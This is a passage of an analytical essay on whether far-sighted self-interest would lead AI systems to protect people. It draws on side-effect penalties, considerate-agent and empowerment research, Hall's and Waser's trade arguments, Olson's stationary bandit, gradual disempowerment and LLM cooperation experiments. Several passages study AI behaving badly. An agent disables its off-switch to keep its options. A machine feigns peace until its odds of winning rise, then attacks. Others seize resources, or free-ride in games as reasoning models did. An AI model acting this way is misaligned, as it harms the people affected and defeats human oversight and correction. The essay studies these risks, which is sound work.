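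The researchers disagree about which baseline to use. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens a door to leave the house. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Turner's baseline starts afresh at every step, so once the door is open, the broken vase counts as the normal result and the agent has no reason to close the door. Krakovna's baseline is a world in which the agent never acted and the door stayed shut, so the agent does have a reason to close it. But the same kind of baseline also led Turner's agent to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

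It may not even be clear what doing nothing means. If the pump-maker stopped giving instructions, its furnaces might cool down safely or explode. A baseline also limits what the agent protects. If a disease was going to kill the trout anyway, Krakovna's agent would get no credit for saving them, because the idle agent it is compared with would have had no trout. Krakovna and her co-authors accept this because they want to discourage only harm the agent causes.

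### Own options and other people's

These results support the protection argument less than they seem to. Agents that preserved their options spared vases, boxes and green cells that their tasks didn't mention, but foresight wasn't the reason. Krakovna's exact agents all had a discount factor of 0.99, yet those with only a task to do broke the vase every time, and designers had to add a reward to stop them.

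Those agents had only one short task, so they had no future in which a vase might be useful. A machine that expected many unknown tasks would have its own reason to spare the vase, much like the agent that doesn't yet know its goal. But the same uncertainty would also give it a reason to interfere with a person's meal. The future-task reward represents this situation, and without a baseline it led the agent to take the sushi.

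The baseline removes the second reason, but a machine acting for its own sake would have no use for a baseline. If it might need the sushi tomorrow, it has a reason to save the sushi even though the person would otherwise have eaten it. Ignoring that possible need makes sense only for designers who want the machine to leave people alone.

Turner's penalty on gains is even further from self-interest. Taking over the town's power station would raise the pump-maker's POWER, its average ability to pursue many objectives. An agent designed to increase its own options would have reason to do this, but the penalty discourages it. When Turner's team penalised only losses, the agent kept its options by disabling its off-switch.

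Since then, researchers have adapted the penalty to language models that use tools and carry out long tasks. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several weaker overseers, which may be smaller models, and adjusts λ after each step based on whether something went wrong. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), most work on side effects in such agents has focused on testing for them during evaluation more than on training.

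### Adding other agents' prospects to the objective

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that in both Turner's and Krakovna's methods, the agent protects its own future options. It leaves a vase intact because it might want the vase, not because the owner does. The agent can therefore fail to protect what people value when they can do things that it can't, or need something that it doesn't.

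Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, therefore add other agents' prospects to the reward. In their simplest version with two agents, the acting agent maximises

α₁ × its own reward + α₂ × the other agent's expected reward

The weights α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients". The agent is selfish when α₂ = 0 and becomes more considerate as α₂ increases. The other agent follows a fixed routine and doesn't learn.

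This was tested in a grid where two agents each need to make a box and leave. Both must collect wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and the second agent loses 100 if it never gets the key. The table shows the results for α₁ = 1.

| Value of α₂ | Considerate agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
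| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

In the first row, the agent keeps the key when it leaves. In the second, it returns the key on its way out, which takes one extra step and saves the other agent 90, so a weight of just over 1/90, or 0.011, is enough. In the third, it waits for the other agent to finish before making its own box, which shifts the delay from the other agent to itself without reducing the total. An agent that preserved only its own options would have a reason to keep the key, in case it needed to get back into the factory.

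When the agents worked one after the other, a very considerate first agent sacrificed more than its help was worth. It carried extra wood to the factory, although the second agent could have fetched the wood at the same cost or less. Concern for one agent could also burden another. In a different grid, one agent had a garden on the shortest path to the exit. When the acting agent gave the gardener a weight of 1, it walked around the garden. When it gave the gardener a weight of 10, it also built a fence at a cost of 50, which forced a third agent to take the long way too.

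This method could protect the trout, but only if someone decided what counted as a reward for them. Alizadeh Alamdari and her co-authors want agents to consider people and also processes such as climate and waterways, though they don't say how to obtain realistic estimates of what others want. They also acknowledge that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, that some versions give the agent a reason never to finish its task, and that someone could set the caring coefficients to make an agent harm others.

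An earlier method, from *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), needs less information. The agent estimates what another would gain or lose by imagining itself in the other's position while keeping its own rewards. This works only if the two want at least some of the same things. A pump-maker that imagined itself as a trout would still value pumps. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues instead define negative side effects by how they affect other agents' ability to act, and look for plans that minimise them.

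### Helping one person at another's expense

Even an assistant that tries to expand one person's options may reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* using *empowerment*, which measures how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. Someone who chooses at random among four moves that lead to four different cells has two bits of empowerment over one step. If boxes block two of the moves, so that both leave the person in place, empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. If the person's actions make no difference, it is zero.

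The measure accounts for influence as well as outcomes. If the pump-maker stocked the river according to its own plan, the town might have plenty of trout but no influence over them. A measure of which states remain possible would not capture that loss.

Yang and her co-authors put an assistant, a user and a bystander in random five-by-five grids with walls and boxes. The assistant learned either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help achieve it. Neither objective included the bystander. The researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if its empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 grids in which this happened.

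| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some of this harm came from indifference. In one grid, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box but left it there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. The freezing is closer to rivalry. An assistant that inferred the user's goal repeatedly froze a bystander who tried to move near the user. Yang and her co-authors suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the goal. The assistant that maximised empowerment already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to freeze anyone.

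In Harris's maze, an AI trapped a human to serve its own goals, whereas these assistants were trying to help someone. The assistants that maximised empowerment did less damage once they could move any box, so more powerful assistants were not always more harmful. Yang and colleagues suggest that being able to move any box gave these assistants more ways to help the user without obstructing the bystander.

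The researchers also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They compared it with the user-only version in 106 grids where that version had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of these grids and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user achieved significantly less.

All these results come from tiny grids in which the bystander never adapts, and the measure covers only the next three steps at any moment. The joint objective would also be harder to use outside these grids. It gave equal weight to one user and one bystander whose possible moves the assistant knew. The pump-maker's designers would have to choose weights for thousands of townspeople, and the machine would need information about what each of them could do.

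## Trade, cooperation and institutions

The townspeople might not need designers to choose weights for them if the pump-maker had its own reasons to treat them well. It buys steel from them, sells them pumps and relies on their courts to enforce its contracts. In its social form, the protection argument says that a far-sighted agent will keep its promises and preserve the institutions that make trade possible, because it needs partners, markets and law. J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser both argued in the 2000s that long-term self-interest would lead intelligent machines to behave ethically.

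### Hall's case for honest machines

Hall, in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, starts from the claim that lying, cheating and stealing are advantageous only in the very short term. As evidence that honest societies do better, he cites World Bank figures on wealth. Natural resources made up 26 per cent of wealth in poor countries but only 2 per cent in rich ones, where about 80 per cent was intangible. Roughly half of that intangible wealth was people's education and skills, and the other half was the value of institutions such as trustworthy courts, which can't be stolen the way ore can. These figures suggest that a whole society gains from honesty, but they don't show that a thief in an honest society would do badly.

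Hall's next premise is that people can hope to die before anyone discovers their misdeeds, whereas an AI has no fixed lifespan and must expect to live with the consequences. In his talk *Ethics for Machines*, he compares cheats to early chess programs that took a pawn with the queen because they didn't look far enough ahead to see that they would lose the queen. He adds that other intelligent machines would make it harder to cheat without being discovered.

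To see how these two points work together, suppose the pump-maker gains 10 pumps a year from honest trade with a steel supplier. In any year it could gain 40 more by cheating, but the supplier would never trade with it again if it discovered the cheating. If the chance of discovery is q, cheating loses the machine an average of q × 10 × γ/(1 − γ) pumps from future trade, so it does better by staying honest when this loss is more than 40.

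| Chance of discovery | Honesty pays if γ is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.98 |

Foresight supports the protection argument more strongly here than it did in the cases of the vase and the trout. A patient enough machine deals honestly even when it would probably get away with cheating, without its designers having to add anything to its objective.

Hall's argument also depends on machines staying this way after they redesign themselves. He looks for traits that a self-improving machine would keep because losing them would make it worse at almost everything. His list includes knowledge, a long planning horizon, the ability to prove itself trustworthy, and self-interest. Self-interest is useful because, as Hall points out, a community can reward or punish an agent only if the agent has something to gain or lose.

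Hall warns that AIs may differ from one another in ability far more than people do, and that those with an early lead in collecting resources could stop needing to return favours. Agents with different goals will also each prefer to control a resource themselves. Hall even suggests that machines might become so much more honest than people that they would refuse to deal with us. Trade would then no longer protect people, even though the machines kept their promises to one another.

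### Waser and the villagers

*Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives more weight to what other agents can do in return. In this version, an agent could reason that a community helps its members achieve their goals, so it is rational for the community to punish anyone who behaves unethically, if only by withholding help. The agent should therefore behave ethically, because it will then get help and avoid interference.

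Waser (2009), in *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, repeats a claim from his 2008 paper on ethics for machines, that ethical behaviour is an attractor for goal-driven systems, a state they tend to move towards. He thinks people are basically moral and behave badly only because they lack foresight or intelligence. If so, a machine with more of both should behave better than we do. But a thief may have calculated correctly that nobody will catch him, and more intelligence would help him make that calculation too.

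In a later paper, *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, Waser (2014) argues that an agent which ignores other people's interests will soon face villagers with "pitchforks and torches". He reports that Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman objected by asking what would happen if the AI were too powerful for the villagers to threaten. Waser replies that a diverse group of agents solves problems better than a single immense one, so even an invulnerable AI would eventually find it worthwhile to be sociable.

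This reply relies on the machine needing people instead of fearing them, but a machine that needs diverse minds may not need human ones. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence could design minds that differed from one another more than people do. The reply also applies only "eventually," and Waser concedes that a badly designed machine could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem.

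By 2014 Waser had stopped relying on foresight alone. He says people are restrained by their moral sense, not their rationality, and he wants to give machines moral emotions that they cannot edit. One would be a desire always to have an equal, because he thinks an agent of unmatched power does a community more harm than good. Designers would have to supply these emotions as final values, so his own proposal no longer depends on the protection argument.

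### What a trading partner is worth

Hall expects both people and machines to gain from trade, even if machines become much more productive than people. He relies on the law of *comparative advantage*, which holds that two parties can benefit from specialising even if one of them is better at everything. In his example, you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets and Joe makes 8 doohickeys, and you give him 12 widgets for all of them. You end up with 52 widgets and 8 doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make alone. Joe gets 12 widgets for eight hours' work, when making them himself would have taken twelve hours.

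The law shows that trading with Joe is better than leaving him alone, but not whether it is better than taking his workbench. Without Joe, you could have made 8 doohickeys and 48 widgets in your eight hours, so the trade is worth 4 widgets a day to you. A robot as fast as you, working at Joe's bench, would make 64 widgets a day. If you and your robots became ten times faster, the trade would still be worth 4 widgets a day, but the bench would be worth 640.

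The law also doesn't guarantee that Joe can live on what he earns. You would never pay more than 16 widgets for his 8 doohickeys, because you could make 16 widgets in the time it would take you to make the doohickeys yourself. If Joe's food and rent cost 20 widgets a day, he will be better off trading but still unable to afford both.

Replying to Hall and Waser, Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their own model predicts that agents will trade and cooperate, but only while they gain more that way than by taking the resources by force or some other means. The model assumes a single planner that knows exactly how every region will respond to its actions. People can resist only as part of a region's predictable behaviour, so the model leaves out much of what makes force risky in practice.

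A large one-time effort deters a machine less if it is patient, as with the sealed cooling system. This weakens the reply, open to defenders, that seizing a workbench takes a lot of effort because Joe will fight for it. If running the town's workshops itself would bring the pump-maker 2 more pumps a year than trading with them, and taking them over would use as much effort as making 80 pumps, it would keep trading at γ = 0.9 but seize them at γ = 0.99. Patience protected the steel supplier because cheating brought a quick gain and a lasting loss, but it makes conquest more attractive because the gains continue long after the one-time loss.

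### The price of a fight

Shulman (2010) argues in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that whether an AI attacks people depends mainly on how much it expects to gain by cooperating, compared with what it expects from an attack, which it could win or lose. He therefore thinks an AI that could plausibly defeat humanity is less dangerous if it can't be confident of winning.

Suppose peace is worth 100 pumps to the machine, victory 120 and defeat nothing. It should attack only if its chance of winning is above 83 per cent. If the town offered better terms, so that peace was worth 114, the chance would have to be above 95 per cent. Shulman proposes reducing this difference between peace and victory, and also building machines whose demands take few resources to satisfy. For example, a machine that wanted only 100 pumps would already get them through peace, so it would gain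 nothing by winning.

However, the machine's chance of winning may rise. If it is 70 per cent now and will be 97 per cent in ten years, then even on the better terms the machine does best to trade peacefully for ten years and then attack. Its good behaviour in the meantime would be sincere in that peace was its best plan, but the town could infer very little from it about what the machine would do later.

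*Coopetition in Biology, Economics, and Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2009) gives three conditions under which two agents may cooperate. Their goals may support each other, they may be able to stay out of each other's way, or at least one may feel compassion for the other. The first two can follow from self-interest, but they can end when circumstances change. Compassion could last longer, but it is a final value, something valued for its own sake, and an agent doesn't gain final values by being far-sighted.

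A balance of power might keep the circumstances from changing. Suppose three machines share the valley and any two could defeat the third. Each has reason to keep its agreements about the river, because the others would unite against it if it cheated. The agreements would cover the volume and temperature of the water, which all three machines need, but no machine would ask for them to protect the trout. They would leave out a town that could do nothing to help or hurt a machine, and would cover the townspeople only if the town was worth having as an ally, as it might be if it could cut off a machine's electricity.

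If a machine robs the weak, its equals might worry that it will rob them next. This worry would help protect people if machines couldn't tell the rule "respect everyone's property" from the rule "respect the property of anyone who can hit back", but agents often can. For example, farmers respect one another's property but take their hens' eggs, and no farmer concludes from this that his neighbour is a thief.

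### The stationary bandit

The economist Mancur Olson studied what happens when one side is strong enough to take whatever it wants but needs the other side to keep producing. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) begins with *roving bandits*, who rob a place and move on. Nobody has much reason to plant or build if bandits will take the results, so there is soon little left for anyone. A *stationary bandit* settles down, keeps other thieves out and turns his own theft into regular taxes, which can leave both him and his subjects better off. Because he takes a share of everything they produce, he has what Olson calls an "encompassing interest" in their productivity. This leads him to keep the peace and pay for other *public goods*, such as flood walls, from which everyone benefits.

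Suppose a ruler wants as much tax revenue as possible, and his subjects work less as taxes rise, so that at a tax rate t they earn a fraction 1 − t of what they would earn untaxed. He collects t × (1 − t) of that untaxed income. A tax of 80 per cent brings him 16 per cent of it, while a tax of 50 per cent brings him 25 per cent, the most he can get. He therefore leaves his subjects half of what they earn, but only because a higher rate would bring him less.

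Suppose also that at this tax rate, spending G on flood walls and courts gives the people a total income of 20√G.

| Spending on public goods | People's income | Tax collected | Ruler keeps | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 60 | 30 | 21 | 30 |
| 25 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 49 | 140 | 70 | 21 | 70 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The ruler spends 25. One more unit of spending would raise income by about 2, but he would collect only half of the increase and so would just break even. His subjects would like him to spend more.

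A ruler with a larger stake in what people earn treats them better. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, prove that a majority whose members earn incomes in the market always redistributes less to itself than an autocrat would. If the majority earns a large enough share of all income, it takes nothing for itself and provides the ideal level of public goods. In the example above, rulers who themselves earned a fifth of the people's income would tax at 37.5 per cent instead of 50, and rulers who earned half of it would tax only to pay for public goods. The pump-maker's stake is even smaller than the autocrat's, because it gains from people's income only if it can turn that income into pumps.

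Olson also explains why a ruler with a longer horizon confiscates less. A ruler who expects to lose power soon does best to confiscate any asset worth more now than the tax he would collect from it before then. Suppose a mill is worth 100 and yields 8 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to stay in power for five years would collect only 40, so he takes the mill, but one who expects to stay for twenty would collect 160, so he leaves it with its owner.

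The risk of losing power works like a discount factor. If a perfectly patient ruler has a 10 per cent chance of being overthrown each year, he values future taxes as if his γ were 0.9. The mill's taxes are then worth 80 to him, so he seizes the mill. If the risk is 5 per cent, they are worth 160, and he leaves it alone. A machine that expects its owners to replace it soon may likewise behave like a roving bandit, however patient its designers made it. Making machines easy to switch off may therefore undermine the benefits of making them far-sighted.

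A ruler's efforts to secure his power can also harm his subjects. A perfectly patient ruler who keeps 25 a year can expect a total of 250 if his yearly risk of losing power is 10 per cent, and 2,500 if it is 1 per cent. He would spend up to 2,250 to reduce the risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and he might well spend it on secret police.

An economist's blog post, *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), objects that real stationary bandits, such as Stalin and Mao, did not act like profit-maximisers. This seriously weakens Olson's account of historical dictatorships. It matters less for a prediction about maximisers, since the pump-maker has no ideology or vanity to distract it from its output.

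Even a ruler who behaves exactly as Olson's model predicts protects little of what his subjects value. He has reason to pay for a hospital that gets workers back to their jobs, but not for a hospice. He has no reason to let people vote, and he has a good reason to stop them from leaving, since emigrants pay no tax. Their free time is also against his interests because it lowers taxable income.

He also has no reason to look after people who produce too little to be worth taxing. According to AcaWiki's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, a summary of Olson's article, hunter-gatherer bands had little incentive to enslave one another because captives' labour wouldn't have covered the cost of controlling them. Low productivity protected those bands from enslavement, but in a valley run by machines it might just make people's land more attractive to him than their taxes.

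### When institutions stop needing people

Most modern states may serve people partly because they depend on them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures respond to human wishes for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting a company. These systems also need people in order to function, which limits how badly they can treat them. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate how much influence this need gives people, because we have never seen a society without it.

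The paper's main example is the economy. Pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending now makes up about 70 per cent. A person can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the customer earns a wage too. If machines did the work, workers would by default stop earning wages, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want to buy.

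Competition can move decisions from people to machines without any machine planning it, because firms that keep people in charge may lose business to firms that don't. A company can copy a trained AI for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also have to follow rules on wages and safety that don't apply to software. Once people expect machines to take over a profession, they stop training for it, which makes the machines more necessary.

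The change then spreads from one system to another. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. A state that collects most of its taxes from AI profits has little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented. It may also gain much more influence over their culture, which would make it harder for them to organise.

Changing one number in Olson's example shows how quickly a state's interest in its people might fade. Suppose machines compete with people for work, so that people's income is only a × 20√G, where a falls from 1 towards 0. A ruler who maximises revenue now spends 25a² on the public goods that make people productive, and people keep 50a². If their earning power halves, his spending on them falls by three-quarters. If it falls to a tenth, they keep a hundredth of what they once kept. The ruler may be richer than ever, since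 he can tax the machines.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay wealthy, through investments or government payments, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the worse one, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to meet their basic needs. Past regimes, however terrible, all relied on people, and Kulveit and colleagues think that is why those that neglected basic human needs eventually collapsed. They also argue that making each AI do what its designers intend wouldn't be enough to prevent this, since each firm's AI could faithfully serve that firm while all of them together pushed people out.

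They accept premise 2 of the protection argument, because institutions depend on people today, but reject premise 3, because machines may become better substitutes.

Perhaps the most obvious objection is that people would notice and stop it. Kulveit and his co-authors reply that pressures in one system weaken people's ability to resist them through another. For example, a government might want to protect jobs just as the companies that replace workers gain the money to lobby against such protection. Their argument shows only that resistance could fail, and governments have often regulated rich industries.

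Sceptics can also point out that labour's share of income has stayed near 60 per cent through a century of automation. *Gradual Disempowerment* answers that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving and arithmetic, and left people to move into more complex work. A machine that could do nearly all mental work would leave them far less work to move into. This forecast is plausible, but the past record can neither confirm nor refute it.

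A third objection is that the argument overstates the importance of usefulness. Rich countries pay pensions to people who will never work again, partly because pensioners vote and partly because other people care about them. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one after oil revenue made the state less dependent on its workers. These examples show that people can keep their rights after an institution needs their labour less. But law and other people's concern then protect them, rather than the institution's need for them, so the examples don't support the protection argument.

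The paper predicts that competition will wear down that concern, because those who refuse to replace people will eventually lose out to those who are willing to. The speed depends on how much the refusal costs. If a country gave up one percentage point of growth a year to keep people in charge, growing at 2 per cent while its rival grew at 3, its economy would be about half the size of its rival's after 70 years. Half of a large economy might be enough to defend the country and support its people. If the country gave up ten points a year, it would fall that far behind in about seven years.

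### Several agents and one lake

Competition can stop far-sighted agents from conserving a resource they all need. The sole owner of a lake leaves fish in the water if they will be worth more later. If five crews share the lake, each knows that the others may catch whatever it leaves, so it has less reason to leave any.

Suppose the lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever the five crews leave each month doubles by the next, up to that limit. Each crew could catch 10 tonnes a month forever. If the lake is depleted, a sole owner who leaves one more tonne in it gets two tonnes next month. A crew that does the same gets only 0.4 tonnes back if the five share the catch equally. If its restraint doesn't change what the others do, even a crew with γ = 1 does better to take the fish now.

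Patience can help if the crews respond to one another. Suppose one crew could break the agreement by taking both its own 10 tonnes and the 50 meant to stay in the water, leaving no fish for later months. It would get 60 tonnes at once but give up 10 tonnes a month, so it would keep the agreement if its monthly γ were above 5/6. This is Hall's argument again, and it works because every crew depends on the same fish and any crew can destroy them.

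In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and his colleagues used almost the same lake to test language models. In their simulation, GovSim, five agents run by a language model decide each month how much to catch and then discuss the results. The stock collapses if it falls below 5 tonnes, and a run succeeds if it lasts 12 months. Other versions replace the lake with a shared pasture or a river that factories pollute. Of the 15 models tested, even the best kept the resource going in fewer than 54 per cent of runs.

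The agents protected the lake much better when they could talk to one another, and also when they were told how much each could catch before the stock would shrink if everyone did the same. Piatti and his colleagues conclude that most of the models failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of their actions on the group. This partly supports Hall and Waser, since the agents did better when they understood the consequences. But telling them the limit also asked them to consider what would happen if everyone acted alike, which is a familiar form of moral reasoning, so it may have made them more considerate as well as better informed. The models date from 2024 or earlier and were much weaker than those of 2026, so their failure rate is weak evidence about current systems.

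More reasoning doesn't always lead to more cooperation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and his colleagues had language models play a repeated game in which they could contribute to a common fund and pay to reward or punish one another. Some ordinary models cooperated at a high level throughout. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, cooperated much less. Hall expected smarter agents to see that they benefit from being honest, but in a game like this an agent can also see that it benefits from letting the others contribute without contributing itself.

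Both experiments tested whether agents would preserve something they all used. The agents in GovSim earned only from their catch, so a group that managed the catch perfectly could have lost every other species in the lake without lowering its score.
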